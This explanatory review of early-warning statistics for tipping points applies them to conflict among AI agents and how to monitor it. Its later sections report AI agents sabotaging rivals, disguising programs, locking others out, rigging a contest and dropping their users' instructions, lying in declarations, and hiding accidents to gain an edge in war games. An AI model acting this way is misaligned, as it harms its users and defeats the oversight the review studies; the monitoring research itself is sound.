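In 2012 Dai and colleagues demonstrated the signal in the laboratory with budding yeast. Yeast cells cooperate to break down sucrose, so a sparse population can starve. The researchers diluted populations by different factors and found larger, slower fluctuations near the point of collapse. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* reproduces these results from the original data and puts the critical dilution factor at 1,600. In a yeast experiment from *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, the population was stable at 1,400 and died out at 1,600. Measurement became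 harder near the threshold because noise grew relative to the signal and the population needed longer observation.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a test on a whole lake. Over three years, researchers added top predators to destabilise the food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the transition was complete.

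These are good tests because the researchers pushed the systems towards a transition themselves and had something to compare them with. But they also chose systems that were likely to have a fold, which nobody can assume about a new group of AI agents.

### When there is no warning, or a false one

A single large shock can push a system into a different state even while it still recovers quickly from small disturbances. If one agent deletes another's files without any earlier friction, the small fluctuations beforehand give no warning. Such a shock can also arise by chance within the system. Boettiger and colleagues cite a study of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age that found no slowing down before the changes and attributed them to chance, although another team reached a different conclusion.

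Conditions can also change too fast for warning signs to help. Kopp, Shwom and colleagues (2016), in *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks*, explain that these signs are useful only if the shift unfolds slowly compared with the system's ordinary fluctuations. A developer who changes a software agent's instructions may raise its reaction k above its restraint a in one step, leaving no gradual approach to detect.

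Some transitions involve no slowing even when conditions change gradually. In one population model that Boettiger and colleagues discuss, the number of prey fluctuates chaotically and its variance falls as collapse approaches. In some vegetation models, a local collapse can spread across the landscape well before any single patch would become unstable on its own. Conflict might likewise spread between groups of agents that would each be stable on their own, and measurements on each group would then give no warning. Slowing can also occur without a tipping point, when a system changes quickly but smoothly and reversibly.

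Even where the signal exists, there may be too few observations to detect it. The standard error of an estimated autocorrelation ρ from n measurements is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). With 25 measurements and a true value of 0.6, estimates will commonly fall between 0.3 and 0.9, a range that covers nearly all of the difference between the stable and the nearly unstable pair in the table above. With 400 measurements, the range narrows to about 0.52 to 0.68. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) finds that reliable detection from such statistics can be difficult even in the best case, and recommends plotting the share of real transitions caught against the share of false alarms to show whether a given amount of data can support a useful warning.

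### The bias from studying only collapses

Researchers often test warning signals on historical disasters. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show why this can mislead. They simulated populations that grow when large but die out below a threshold size. They held all conditions constant, so no population was moving towards a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance.

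The researchers found that variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more just before each collapse than in the full set of simulations. A population can cross the threshold by chance only through a run of losses. During such a run, each measurement is close to the last, which raises autocorrelation, and the values spread out, which raises variance. These increases look like a sign of slower recovery even when recovery has not slowed.

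Boettiger and Hastings argue that, at the moment of the forecast, a population in this position would probably still recover, so the later collapse of these populations doesn't show that the signal was right. Many other populations had similar runs of losses and returned to normal, but a study that selects only collapses leaves them out.

The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence. An investigator could make the same mistake by finding in logs that autocorrelation rose before most serious conflicts between AI agents, and concluding that rising autocorrelation usually leads to conflict. Estimating how often it does also requires logs from agents that never came into conflict. Controlled experiments avoid the problem by keeping every run, whatever its outcome.

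Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of a system approaching a fold to each of the 266 collapses, and none of the fits showed such an approach. A stricter test of this kind can reduce the bias, but they warn that it can still be biased.

### Social media, banks and stock markets

Evidence from human societies is mixed. Kuehn and colleagues analysed about 477 million tweets from the second half of 2009 and found that the variance and autocorrelation of the hashtags for Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas rose before each event.

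Bentley, Maddison and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this work in *Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics* (2014). People know when Halloween is, so they tweet more about it as it approaches, and the growing volume raises both statistics. Kuehn and colleagues presented the work only as a first step and chose known dates deliberately. Still, the result shows that a scheduled event can look like an approaching tipping point. A group of agents with a shared deadline might produce a similar pattern without any conflict.

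Bentley and colleagues add that some social turning points seem to come without warning. For example, the number of British banks grew by about 2.7% a year until 1810, then declined by about 1.2% a year for two centuries. They found no record from the time of anything that would have predicted the reversal, though this is weaker evidence than a statistical test. They suggest looking instead at how agents are connected, how much they differ and what would make each one change its behaviour.

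Stock markets have much longer records. Guttal and colleagues found no convincing rise in autocorrelation in the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but variance rose before all four. Their explanation, which is consistent with the formulas above, is that the shocks grew stronger while the recovery rate stayed the same.

Over 115 years, stock market variability rose strongly in sixteen periods. Nine preceded a major crash or a smaller crisis, and seven were false alarms, a precision of 56%. But that figure counts even very early warnings as correct. One of the nine periods began more than four years before the dot-com crash, and another ended more than two years before the crash of 1929. Only seven of the sixteen began within a year before a crisis, so an investor could not have used the signal to tell when to sell.

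Tu, D'Odorico and Suweis (2020), in *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse*, also found that the standard deviation rose in cryptocurrencies while autocorrelation stayed high without a clear trend. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that the signals differed across seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that early warnings are universal, but says volatility was often stable or falling before the same four stock market crashes. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Guttal and colleagues used the variance of prices after removing their trend, while volatility usually means the variance of daily returns. In their own data, the variance of detrended prices rose consistently before some crashes where volatility did not.

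### Do abrupt collapses rule out a warning?

Truong and Truong (2025) object more broadly in *Entropy Collapse* that critical slowing down applies only to continuous transitions, so a discontinuous collapse gives no warning. They study systems that keep reinforcing whatever is already common, such as a language model repeatedly trained on its own output. In their model, α is the strength of this reinforcement and β is the share of fresh variety that enters at each step. Diversity collapses discontinuously when α exceeds 1/(1 − β).

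The fold is a counterexample because its recovery rate, 2√μ, falls smoothly to zero before the state jumps. The jump occurs when the resting point disappears, and undoing the cause does not simply restore the earlier state. *Entropy Collapse* classifies folds as continuous transitions, whereas *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) describes them as discontinuous. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) also treats abruptness and slowing down as features of the same transitions.

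The model's equations also produce the slowing that Truong and Truong deny. Their first theorem implies that each step multiplies a small disturbance to the diverse state by (1 − β)α. This factor reaches 1 at the threshold, which is α ≈ 1.003 when β = 0.003. With this β, a disturbance takes about 6 steps to halve at α = 0.9 and about 230 at α = 1.

Using entropy to measure diversity makes this harder to see. Entropy is at its maximum in the diverse state, so a small disturbance lowers it only in proportion to the square of the disturbance. But for small random disturbances, entropy's autocorrelation would still rise, from about 0.81 to 0.99 between those two values of α.

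A large shock could tip this system slightly early, but not before recovery has slowed. When α is 1 or less, every step moves the system back towards diversity, so there is no collapsed state for a shock to push it into. With β = 0.003, a shock could therefore tip the system early only when α is between 1 and about 1.003, where a small disturbance already takes more than 230 steps to halve.

### What defenders answer

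Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, who helped develop the method, accept many of these limits. In *Anticipating critical transitions* (2012), they call slowing down a "broad spectrum" indicator, meaning it can reveal a loss of stability but not what will follow. For systems with large shocks, they suggest looking for flickering, in which the system switches briefly to the other state and back, as when two agents sometimes fall into bursts of mutual retaliation and then make peace. Flickering shows which state the system might move to, but the warning would be useless if an agent did something irreversible during the first burst.

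Quick recovery can make a closely connected network look safer than it is. Connections help repair local damage until conditions become bad enough for the whole network to shift together. Caribbean coral reefs, for example, recovered from repeated storms, then collapsed in the 1980s after a disease killed the sea urchins that ate their algae.

Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 papers that applied warning signals to real data and found that 67.8% reported success and only 3.4% reported clear failure. They caution that most of these studies looked back at known transitions and that journals favour positive results, so the figures don't measure how likely a new warning is to be right. They see more promise in comparing similar systems to find the least resilient one, which doesn't require forecasting when it will tip.

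*Proximity to explosive synchronization determines network collapse and recovery trajectories* (2025) points out that the standard indicators cannot distinguish an abrupt transition from a smooth one or from the start of regular oscillations. In 2021 Bury and colleagues trained a deep-learning classifier on simulated series approaching each of these kinds of transition. It estimated which kind was coming and gave more reliable warnings than variance or autocorrelation on systems outside its training data, including records of ancient climate. A 2023 successor handles systems that change in discrete steps, as agents taking turns do, and researchers tested it on beating clusters of chick heart cells. Such classifiers can extract more information from a gradual approach to a transition, but they can't warn of a transition that happens without one. Their reliability also depends on whether the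 simulated training data resemble the agents' behaviour.

The most direct option is to measure recovery itself. In three models of spreading deserts, Dakos found that slower recovery after a deliberate disturbance was the only consistently reliable sign among those tested. Ecologists can rarely disturb a whole ecosystem repeatedly, but developers can provoke test copies of their agents. The provocation should make both agents more hostile, so that it changes their total hostility and not just the difference between them. In the symmetric example, about 8% of the extra hostility remains after five units of time when k = 0.5, and about 61% remains when k = 0.9.

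## Tests of the warning signals in simulated communities

Researchers can provoke the same simulated community thousands of times and keep every result, including runs in which nothing went wrong. This avoids the bias of studying only communities that collapsed. In most simulations so far, cooperation fails because agents copy successful cheaters, not because they retaliate, so the results apply more directly to norm erosion than to spirals of retaliation.

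### A single cheater

Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, simulated 100 agents whose links to one another change over time. Each agent is either a cooperator or a cheater. For each of its neighbours, a cooperator loses c and gives that neighbour a benefit b = 3c. A cheater loses nothing and gives nothing. With m cooperating and n cheating neighbours, a cooperator earns m(b − c) − nc and a cheater earns mb, so a cheater always earns more than a cooperator with the same neighbours.

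At every step, a newcomer replaces a randomly chosen agent. The newcomer picks a role model, copies its strategy, and links to the role model with probability 0.6 and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q. An agent's chance of becoming the role model is proportional to (1 + δ)^payoff, where δ is the selection strength. If c is 1 and a cooperator and a cheater each have ten cooperating neighbours, they earn 20 and 30 respectively. A newcomer is then 2.6 times as likely to copy the cheater as the cooperator under strong selection (δ = 0.1), and 5% more likely under weak selection (δ = 0.005).

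*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that imitation based on performance alone also tends to lead to poor collective outcomes in large groups of language models.

Cavaliere and colleagues let a community of cooperators run for 1,000 steps, added one cheater and waited until cheating had either died out or taken over. They did this 20,000 times for each value of q, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. A high q makes the community more prosperous because each cooperator helps more neighbours, but it also gives a cheater more cooperators to exploit. The cheaters failed over a wide range of q, but their chance of taking over rose steeply once q passed a threshold. This threshold was lower under strong selection.

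Cooperation was much harder to restore than to lose. When the researchers put a single cooperator into a community of cheaters, cooperation did not reliably take over at any value of q. Restoring it required several cooperators at once. This may be a sign of hysteresis, but starting with a single cooperator is also a severe test, since even without selection a lone newcomer's strategy would take over a community of 100 only about 1% of the time.

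### Four indicators

The researchers measured four things in every trial.

| Indicator | What it measures | Change as collapse approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate | 1 divided by the number of steps until no cheaters remain | Falls |
| Largest number of cheaters | The peak during the trial | Rises |
| Average number of links | Links per agent | Rises |
| Ratio of cooperative to exploitative links | Links between two cooperators, relative to links between a cooperator and a cheater | Falls |

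All four signals changed before the collapse, which the researchers placed at the value of q where cheaters take over in half the trials. The falling return rate looks like critical slowing down, but part of the fall may come from how they defined it. They set the return rate to 0 whenever the cheaters took over, and reported the median of all trials. The median would therefore fall as takeovers became more common, even if the successful recoveries were no slower. For example, if 40% of trials end in a takeover, five in six of the successful recoveries are faster than the median.

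The average number of links had the most consistent trend, probably because q directly controls how many links newcomers make. But it could be misleading under weak selection, where raising q increases the number of links but at first slightly reduces the risk to cooperation.

To test accuracy, the researchers compared pairs of settings and checked whether a change in an indicator matched a change in risk. All four indicators were more accurate under strong selection. Under weak selection, the data had to include values of q above about 0.8, close to the collapse, for all four to be accurate. In a preprint, Cavaliere and colleagues described all four as "poorly signaling" the risk under weak selection, while the published version reports moderate accuracy even far from collapse for all but the number of links. The ratio of links was generally the most accurate under weak selection, but calculating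 it requires knowing who the cheaters are.

The main trials compare separate communities, each with a fixed q, so they don't show a warning developing as one community deteriorates. A real community could drift towards the threshold without outside interference. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) describes a related model in which the tendency to form random links evolves. Cooperation evolves when agents make few random links, but it then favours agents that make more, and the extra links eventually destroy cooperation. Cavaliere and colleagues also simulated communities in which newcomers sometimes switched strategy by chance, so that cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered, and most indicators still detected the rising risk.

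### Outbreaks without slowing

A community can recover quickly from almost every disturbance and still be vulnerable to a particular one. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2015), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, study collapses of this kind. They compare the community to a population free of a disease, which can look stable for years until someone brings in the infection. The community still recovers quickly from other disturbances, so there is no slowing of recovery to detect before the collapse.

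One example is a network of 50,000 agents playing the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on a road blocked by snow and each chooses whether to dig. If both dig, each gets 0.6 points. If only one digs, that driver gets 0.2 and the other gets 1. If neither digs, both get 0. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner defects does better by cooperating than by defecting.

At each step, the simulation picks a link at random. With probability p, one of the two agents loses the link and the other gets a new neighbour. Otherwise, one agent copies the other's strategy. Both rules favour the strategy that is doing better in the whole population. When p is about 0.93 to 0.96, sudden, large outbreaks of defection interrupt long periods in which nearly everyone cooperates.

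The proposed warning signal is the growth of the outbreak itself. Once defection starts to spread, the deviation from full cooperation grows roughly as e^(λt), so its logarithm rises in a straight line with slope λ. The price of the fly book on Amazon rose in the same way. A positive slope is the warning, and it can appear only after the triggering event. If λ is 0.5 per hour and the point of no return is a 10% deviation, a monitor that detects the outbreak at 1% gives 4.6 hours of lead time, and one that detects it at 0.1% gives 9.2 hours.

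Kuehn and colleagues show only that the slope changes before outbreaks in the game. They set no alarm threshold there, so they could not measure a false alarm rate. They did test thresholds on measles records from 60 British cities between 1944 and 1966, counting an alarm as correct if a substantial outbreak followed within two and a half months. The method did better than chance but was far from perfect. It gave false alarms when it estimated the slope from only a few data points, and missed most outbreaks when it used many.

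In a simulated epidemic, the number of links between infected and healthy agents gave an earlier warning than the number of infected agents. Similarly, tracking which peaceful AI agents are in contact with hostile ones might be more informative than counting the hostile ones.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few steps

In *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory*, Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2025) used software to find the warning pattern. Evolutionary graph theory studies how strategies spread through a network. In the paper's simulations, 10 of 100 agents start as defectors. At each step, a random agent copies a neighbour's strategy and is more likely to copy a more successful neighbour. Every run ends with all agents cooperating or all defecting.

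The researchers ran 20,000 simulations for each setting and trained five deep-learning models to predict the outcome. The models received the number of cooperators, defectors and links of each type at every step of an observation window lasting 30 to 1,000 steps.

Under weak selection, all five models had low precision and caught only a small share of the collapses, especially with short windows. Their high overall accuracy means little because collapse was rare. With no selection at all, defectors who start as 10% of the population take over in about 10% of runs, so a program that always predicts recovery is right about 90% of the time.

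Under strong selection, collapses were common enough to make accuracy a fairer measure. Accuracy was only about 0.6 with windows of 100 steps or fewer, and much higher with 500 or 1,000. But 1,000 steps is an average of ten updates per agent, and by then the outcome of many runs may be largely settled, so even an accurate prediction could leave too little lead time.

Accuracy also improved when the reward for defecting was higher and when the network had a few highly connected agents. A model trained on one kind of community might therefore do worse on another.

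### A town of language models

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same signals among AI agents. Its simulated town, CIVA, has 25 agents that live off three shared factories. The agents are built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each starts with about eight units of resources, uses about one a day, and dies if it runs out.

The agents talk to one another, choose where to work and can pay to add a new agent to the town. They can also give resources away, attack one another or propose merging two factories. An attacker is more likely to succeed if it is richer than its target. If it succeeds, it kills the target and takes everything the target has. A failed attack has no effect.

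The researchers changed the agents' values by adding a few sentences to their instructions. For example, they removed benevolence by telling agents to be indifferent to others' needs. One of these agents gave an ally cash to strengthen their alliance and later attacked the ally with the message "Sorry, it's just business." When every agent lacked benevolence, the town's population quickly collapsed.

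The team also varied the share of agents with a changed value, in steps of 25 percentage points. They report that the average population changed abruptly when about 25% of agents lacked benevolence and when about 75% had an added emphasis on power. These thresholds are rough. In the more detailed results, the team puts the threshold for benevolence closer to 50% and says that populations with the emphasis on power approached zero at about 50%. They ran each setting only three times, with 15 agents at the start. Each agent received the changed value at random, so a 25% setting could easily mean two agents or five. Experiments on social conventions test such thresholds more directly.

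### Stable and unstable population sizes

To estimate how close a town was to collapse, Zhang and colleagues simulated towns with starting populations from 3 to 33, giving each agent a 50% chance of having the changed value. For each population size, they estimated how much it changed on average by the next day, then fitted a curve to the results.

Where the curve crosses zero, the population neither grows nor shrinks on average. The upper crossing is a stable size, because larger towns shrink towards it and somewhat smaller ones grow towards it. The lower crossing is unstable, and a town below it tends to shrink until everyone is dead. The gap between the two crossings is roughly how many agents a town at its stable size can lose at once and still recover.

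They also calculated lag-1 autocorrelation, which rises when recovery slows. The last column below converts it into the time a disturbance would take to halve.

| Agents' values | Gap between stable and unstable sizes | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 days |
| Unchanged | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 days |
| Without power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 days |
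| Without benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 days |

As the theory predicts, autocorrelation is higher where the gap is smaller. But the experiment compared different sets of towns, and no town moved gradually from one condition to another, so it doesn't show that autocorrelation would have risen in time to warn anyone. Both columns also come from the same runs, so their agreement is not an independent check.

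Most of the differences in autocorrelation are small, and only the result without tradition clearly differs from the others. Each figure comes from 5,320 pairs of consecutive days. Even if those pairs formed one continuous series, the standard error of the difference between 0.985 and 0.989 would be about 0.003, almost as large as the difference itself.

The halving times are also hard to trust, because the average run across the project lasted only 46 days. The researchers subtracted an average from each population figure but did not remove trends, so a town growing steadily from three agents would show high autocorrelation whether or not it recovered slowly from disturbances. They also excluded the runs that collapsed, where a warning would have mattered.

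Population is a poor measure of conflict because agents also die of scarcity. The original 25 agents need about 25 units a day, which is the most the factories can produce. If the agents spread out evenly, they produce only about 17. Merging all three factories would raise output to almost 25, but before that happens some agents will probably starve even if nobody attacks.

A town can also be fragile when its agents are not hostile. In one example town without the power value, agents gave each other resources and insisted on equality. This weakened their incentive to expand, and the population declined. An observer who saw only the population figures could mistake this decline for a sign of conflict.

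Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns with a model from Mistral, and the effect of benevolence persisted in towns of 100 agents. They caution that the exact thresholds depend on the model, and that they deliberately made resources scarce to put the towns under stress.

### A prospective test

In a prospective test, the experimenter would fix the indicator, the observation window and the alarm threshold before the first run. In some towns, the experimenter would then remove benevolence gradually, for example by changing one agent's instructions every ten days. Other towns would get the same change all at once or not at all. The unchanged towns would show the false alarm rate, and the suddenly changed towns would show whether the monitor misses collapses that don't build up gradually.

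The runs would have to be much longer than 46 days, since a disturbance seems to take that long to halve even in an unchanged town. Resources should be plentiful in at least some of the towns, and the monitor should track attacks separately from deaths by starvation. The tests should also compare the monitor with a simple alternative, such as an alarm based on the number of attacks in the past week. If the simple alarm gives as much lead time with no more false alarms, there is little reason to calculate autocorrelation.

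An experimenter could also use a simulation to locate the point of no return. They could save a town's state every day, restart several copies from each saved day with the original values restored, and count how many recover. The last day from which most copies recover is the point of no return for that intervention.

Such a test would need many runs. If 100 towns collapsed and the monitor warned of 70 in time, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would still be about 61% to 79%. But the cost is manageable. Zhang and colleagues' 312 runs cost about $3,700, or $12 each, although longer runs would cost more.

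## Experiments in which AI agents come into conflict

In an August 2026 experiment by Anthropic, AI agents locked one another out of a shared machine, though they had no instructions to fight. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model. Each agent had to move a Python program, which ran on a separate machine, to a different language from the other two, so at most one could succeed. None of them knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test, but it doesn't describe the case.

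### From interference to lockout

Each agent was only doing its job, but installing one version of the program meant displacing another. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to protect their own versions and sabotage the others'. They wrote scripts that kept shutting down whatever a rival had started, and as the sabotage grew more aggressive, they went as far as writing programs that copied themselves. They also disguised some of their programs as harmless tools or as another agent's work.

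In many runs, one agent ended the fight by cancelling the others' access to the machine. An agent built on Mythos Preview considered this step and described it in its written reasoning as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. In other runs, some agents gave up and refused to escalate further. Sometimes the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. In many of these runs, they left notes apologising for the sabotage, cleaned it up and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", meaning a hidden background program.

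Anthropic doesn't report testing a monitor on these runs, so the right-hand column below is an inference about what an observer with complete logs could have noticed.

| Stage | What the agents did | What an observer could probably have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Displaced one another's versions | The program switching back and forth between languages, with changes from three accounts |
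| Suspicion | Assumed that the others meant harm | Written reasoning that describes the others as opponents |
| Protection | Guarded their own versions | New scripts that watch the program and restore one version of it |
| Sabotage | Shut down rivals' programs and disguised their own | Programs that stop soon after they start, and files that don't match the account that created them |
| Lockout | Cancelled rivals' access | A change to accounts or permissions |
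| Withdrawal or truce | Gave up, or agreed to stop | Less activity and, after a truce, notes between agents and deleted scripts |

The switching between languages probably gives the earliest warning. An observer can notice it without judging anyone's intentions, and it resembles the back-and-forth in the edit logs of the Wikipedia bots. But it would set off false alarms wherever programmers legitimately replace each other's work. A lockout is much easier to recognise, since few ordinary tasks require one agent to cancel another's access, but by then the fight may be over.

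Disguised actions are a problem for any method that needs to know who did what to whom, such as a Hawkes model with a separate branching ratio for each pair of agents. If one agent commits sabotage under another's name, the method will attribute it to the wrong agent. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to cancel accounts, so they could probably have altered records kept there. An observer would do better to keep the logs elsewhere.

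Hostile acts stop when the agents make peace, but also when one agent has locked out the other two or when two have given up. A monitor that counted only hostile acts would show the same apparent recovery in all three cases.

### How the runs ended

Anthropic counts a run as ending by force if a lockout settled it, by passivity if all agents but one refused to take part, and by truce if all agents agreed on a resolution. About 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each model had dozens of runs still unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, so an operator who checked only at the end of the four hours would usually have missed the whole conflict.

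The 98% figure overstates how gentle Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by locking out the others, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly but aren't necessarily better at coordinating. The locked-out agents could do nothing to regain access, so whether the lockout was permanent depended on the winner.

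A truce between agents can also be a poor outcome for their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When Rust won, the other agents dropped their own users' instructions. Anthropic presents this as an example of a wider tradeoff, in which agents that can settle conflicts among themselves become harder to oversee.

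Every run gave the agents incompatible goals, and Anthropic reports no comparison runs with compatible goals, so the experiment can't show the false alarm rate of any warning sign. The agents in each run were also copies of one model, and Anthropic found elsewhere in the same research that such copies tend to act alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Conflict in a group of different models might develop differently.

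### War on the first move

Some conflicts between agents give an observer no chance to intervene before they begin. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game in which each agent chooses every period whether to attack or do nothing. The payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting, but the first attack ends the game.

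Games lasted at most ten periods. In all but one version, the agents knew only that the number of periods was unknown. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of every version against copies of themselves.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents (baseline) | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
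| Two agents who know that there are ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Across all versions of the game, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet had no wars in the baseline game.

Part of the increase with three agents comes from having one more agent that could attack. GPT-5 Mini went to war in 75% of its baseline games, the rate expected if two agents each independently attack half the time (1 − 0.5² = 0.75). A third such agent would raise the rate to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) without any agent becoming more aggressive. The observed rate was 95%, which in 20 games is too close to 87.5% to show any further effect. But Sonnet's rate rose from zero to 30%, and adding another agent that never attacks can't explain that. Chupilkin suggests that agents feel more exposed when they have to trust two others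 instead of one.

The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Chupilkin argues that they helped the agents build trust, and agents did use them to promise restraint and propose rules, such as announcing any attack one period ahead. But agents could not read each other's messages until the next period, and in the first period 51 wars broke out in the version without messages and 33 in the version with them. Only one more war broke out in each version after that. So nearly all of the reduction must have come from the agents knowing that they could send messages, or from the different wording of the prompt, rather than from what they wrote to each other.

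In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents built up industry and armies while drawing on a shared environment. Letting agents declare future attacks lowered the risk of extinction without suppressing conflict, and some agents lied in their declarations even without permission to do so. Agents that could see their neighbours' status attacked more often, but they also coexisted better and preserved more of the environment. A monitor that only counted attacks would have rated these groups as more dangerous.

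The first attack ends Chupilkin's game, so nobody can retaliate. The game therefore measures how readily agents start a conflict, but not loop gain or how a clash grows. In the baseline, nearly every war begins with the first recorded action, so a monitor of the agents' actions has almost no lead time.

The only earlier evidence would be the agents' reasoning. In one baseline game, GPT-5 explained that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". A monitor that read this before the attack took effect could still block the attack. However, the prompt has models give their action first and their explanation last, so they may have written some explanations after choosing. Chupilkin cautions against treating these explanations as a direct view of what drove the decision.

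### Known endings and deadlines

When both agents know that there are ten periods, backward induction gives them a reason to attack from the start. In the tenth period there is no future cooperation left to protect, so each does better by attacking. If both will attack in the tenth period, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. This argument appeared explicitly in the explanations from Gemini and GPT-5. Three quarters of these wars began in the first period, and only one war began in the last.

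Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested deadlines in a much more complex game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers in a dispute over territory. Each turn, each side announced what it intended to do, then chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. Payne gave each action a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities, with all-out conventional war at 100 and a limited nuclear strike at 450. The models couldn't see these values.

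Payne ran 21 games. Nine had no deadline apart from a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between the two kinds of game. The median of its highest escalation level in each game was 175 without a deadline, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline it was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of eight with a deadline.

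These figures are peaks. GPT-5.2's average action rose much less, from 78 to 200, so most of its turns stayed well below the level of nuclear use, even in games that ended in disaster. The other models' averages barely changed (187 to 198 for Claude and 183 to 180 for Gemini). A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have seen an unusually restrained agent.

The deadline may not be the whole cause, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the side that hesitates faces annihilation, and in another, defeat will destroy the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two influences.

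A scenario about mineral deposits has a deadline and a winner-takes-all rule, but no threat to anyone's survival. GPT-5.2's peaks there were 450 to 725, compared with 125 to 450 in scenarios without a deadline and 725 to 1,000 in the more frightening scenarios with one. This suggests that the deadline matters and that the frightening stories add to its effect, though GPT-5.2 played each of these scenarios only twice.

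Unlike Chupilkin's known ending, Payne's deadlines didn't reliably bring the conflict forward. Half of the games with a deadline ended more than two turns before it, and the rest lasted until the final two turns or the deadline itself. In some of these longer games, a model facing certain defeat gambled on a nuclear strike or threat. Deadlines are often known in advance, so a monitor could watch more closely as one approaches.

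### Accidents that nobody admits

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a side chose an action at level 125 or above, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The side responsible learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the more severe action. If the risk is 10% per action, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

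Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the opponent about them, but none did, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Some models tried to benefit from looking reckless. Gemini, for instance, reasoned that an accident had made it seem more willing to take risks than it was, and decided to use that impression to secure its gains.

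GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident, once from 950 and once from 725. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on turn 4 of a game in which both sides were told that the other was about to strike.

Payne's models had the information that contrition requires, namely when they were at fault, but some of them used it to seek an advantage instead. An observer who sees only the actions has only the information the opponent has. Logging what an AI agent tried to do, as well as what happened, would make accidents easier to recognise.

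The number of accidents results from Payne's rules and does not measure how often real agents make mistakes. Under those rules, accidents can only escalate the conflict, whereas a real malfunction could just as well cancel an attack. The models' behavior after an accident is a more useful finding, since the rules left them free to disclose it.

### Gradual climbs and sudden jumps

Payne reports that the models generally escalated through intermediate steps. When Claude played Gemini in a scenario about the trust of allies, escalation reached 850 in a 16-turn game. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely stopped the escalation. Of 268 actions at the nuclear level, only 25% were followed by a less severe action from the opponent.

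Under deadline pressure, GPT-5.2 and Gemini sometimes skipped the intermediate steps. In one game between them, GPT-5.2 chose an action at level 175 on turn 17, then fell back to a conventional assault (80) on turn 18. On turn 19 it chose a series of nuclear strikes (725), and an accident turned the strikes into all-out war. A monitor following the trend would have reported falling hostility just before the worst act of the game.

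The models themselves had trouble anticipating such jumps. Each side had to predict the other's next action before choosing its own. Claude's predictions came within 50 points of the actual value 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. But between 6% and 11% of predictions were at least 200 points too low, some of them at the decisive moment.

Before the strike on turn 19, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack. In another game, it noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. A forecaster that expects the next turn to resemble the last few can do well on average but fails when an agent escalates suddenly.

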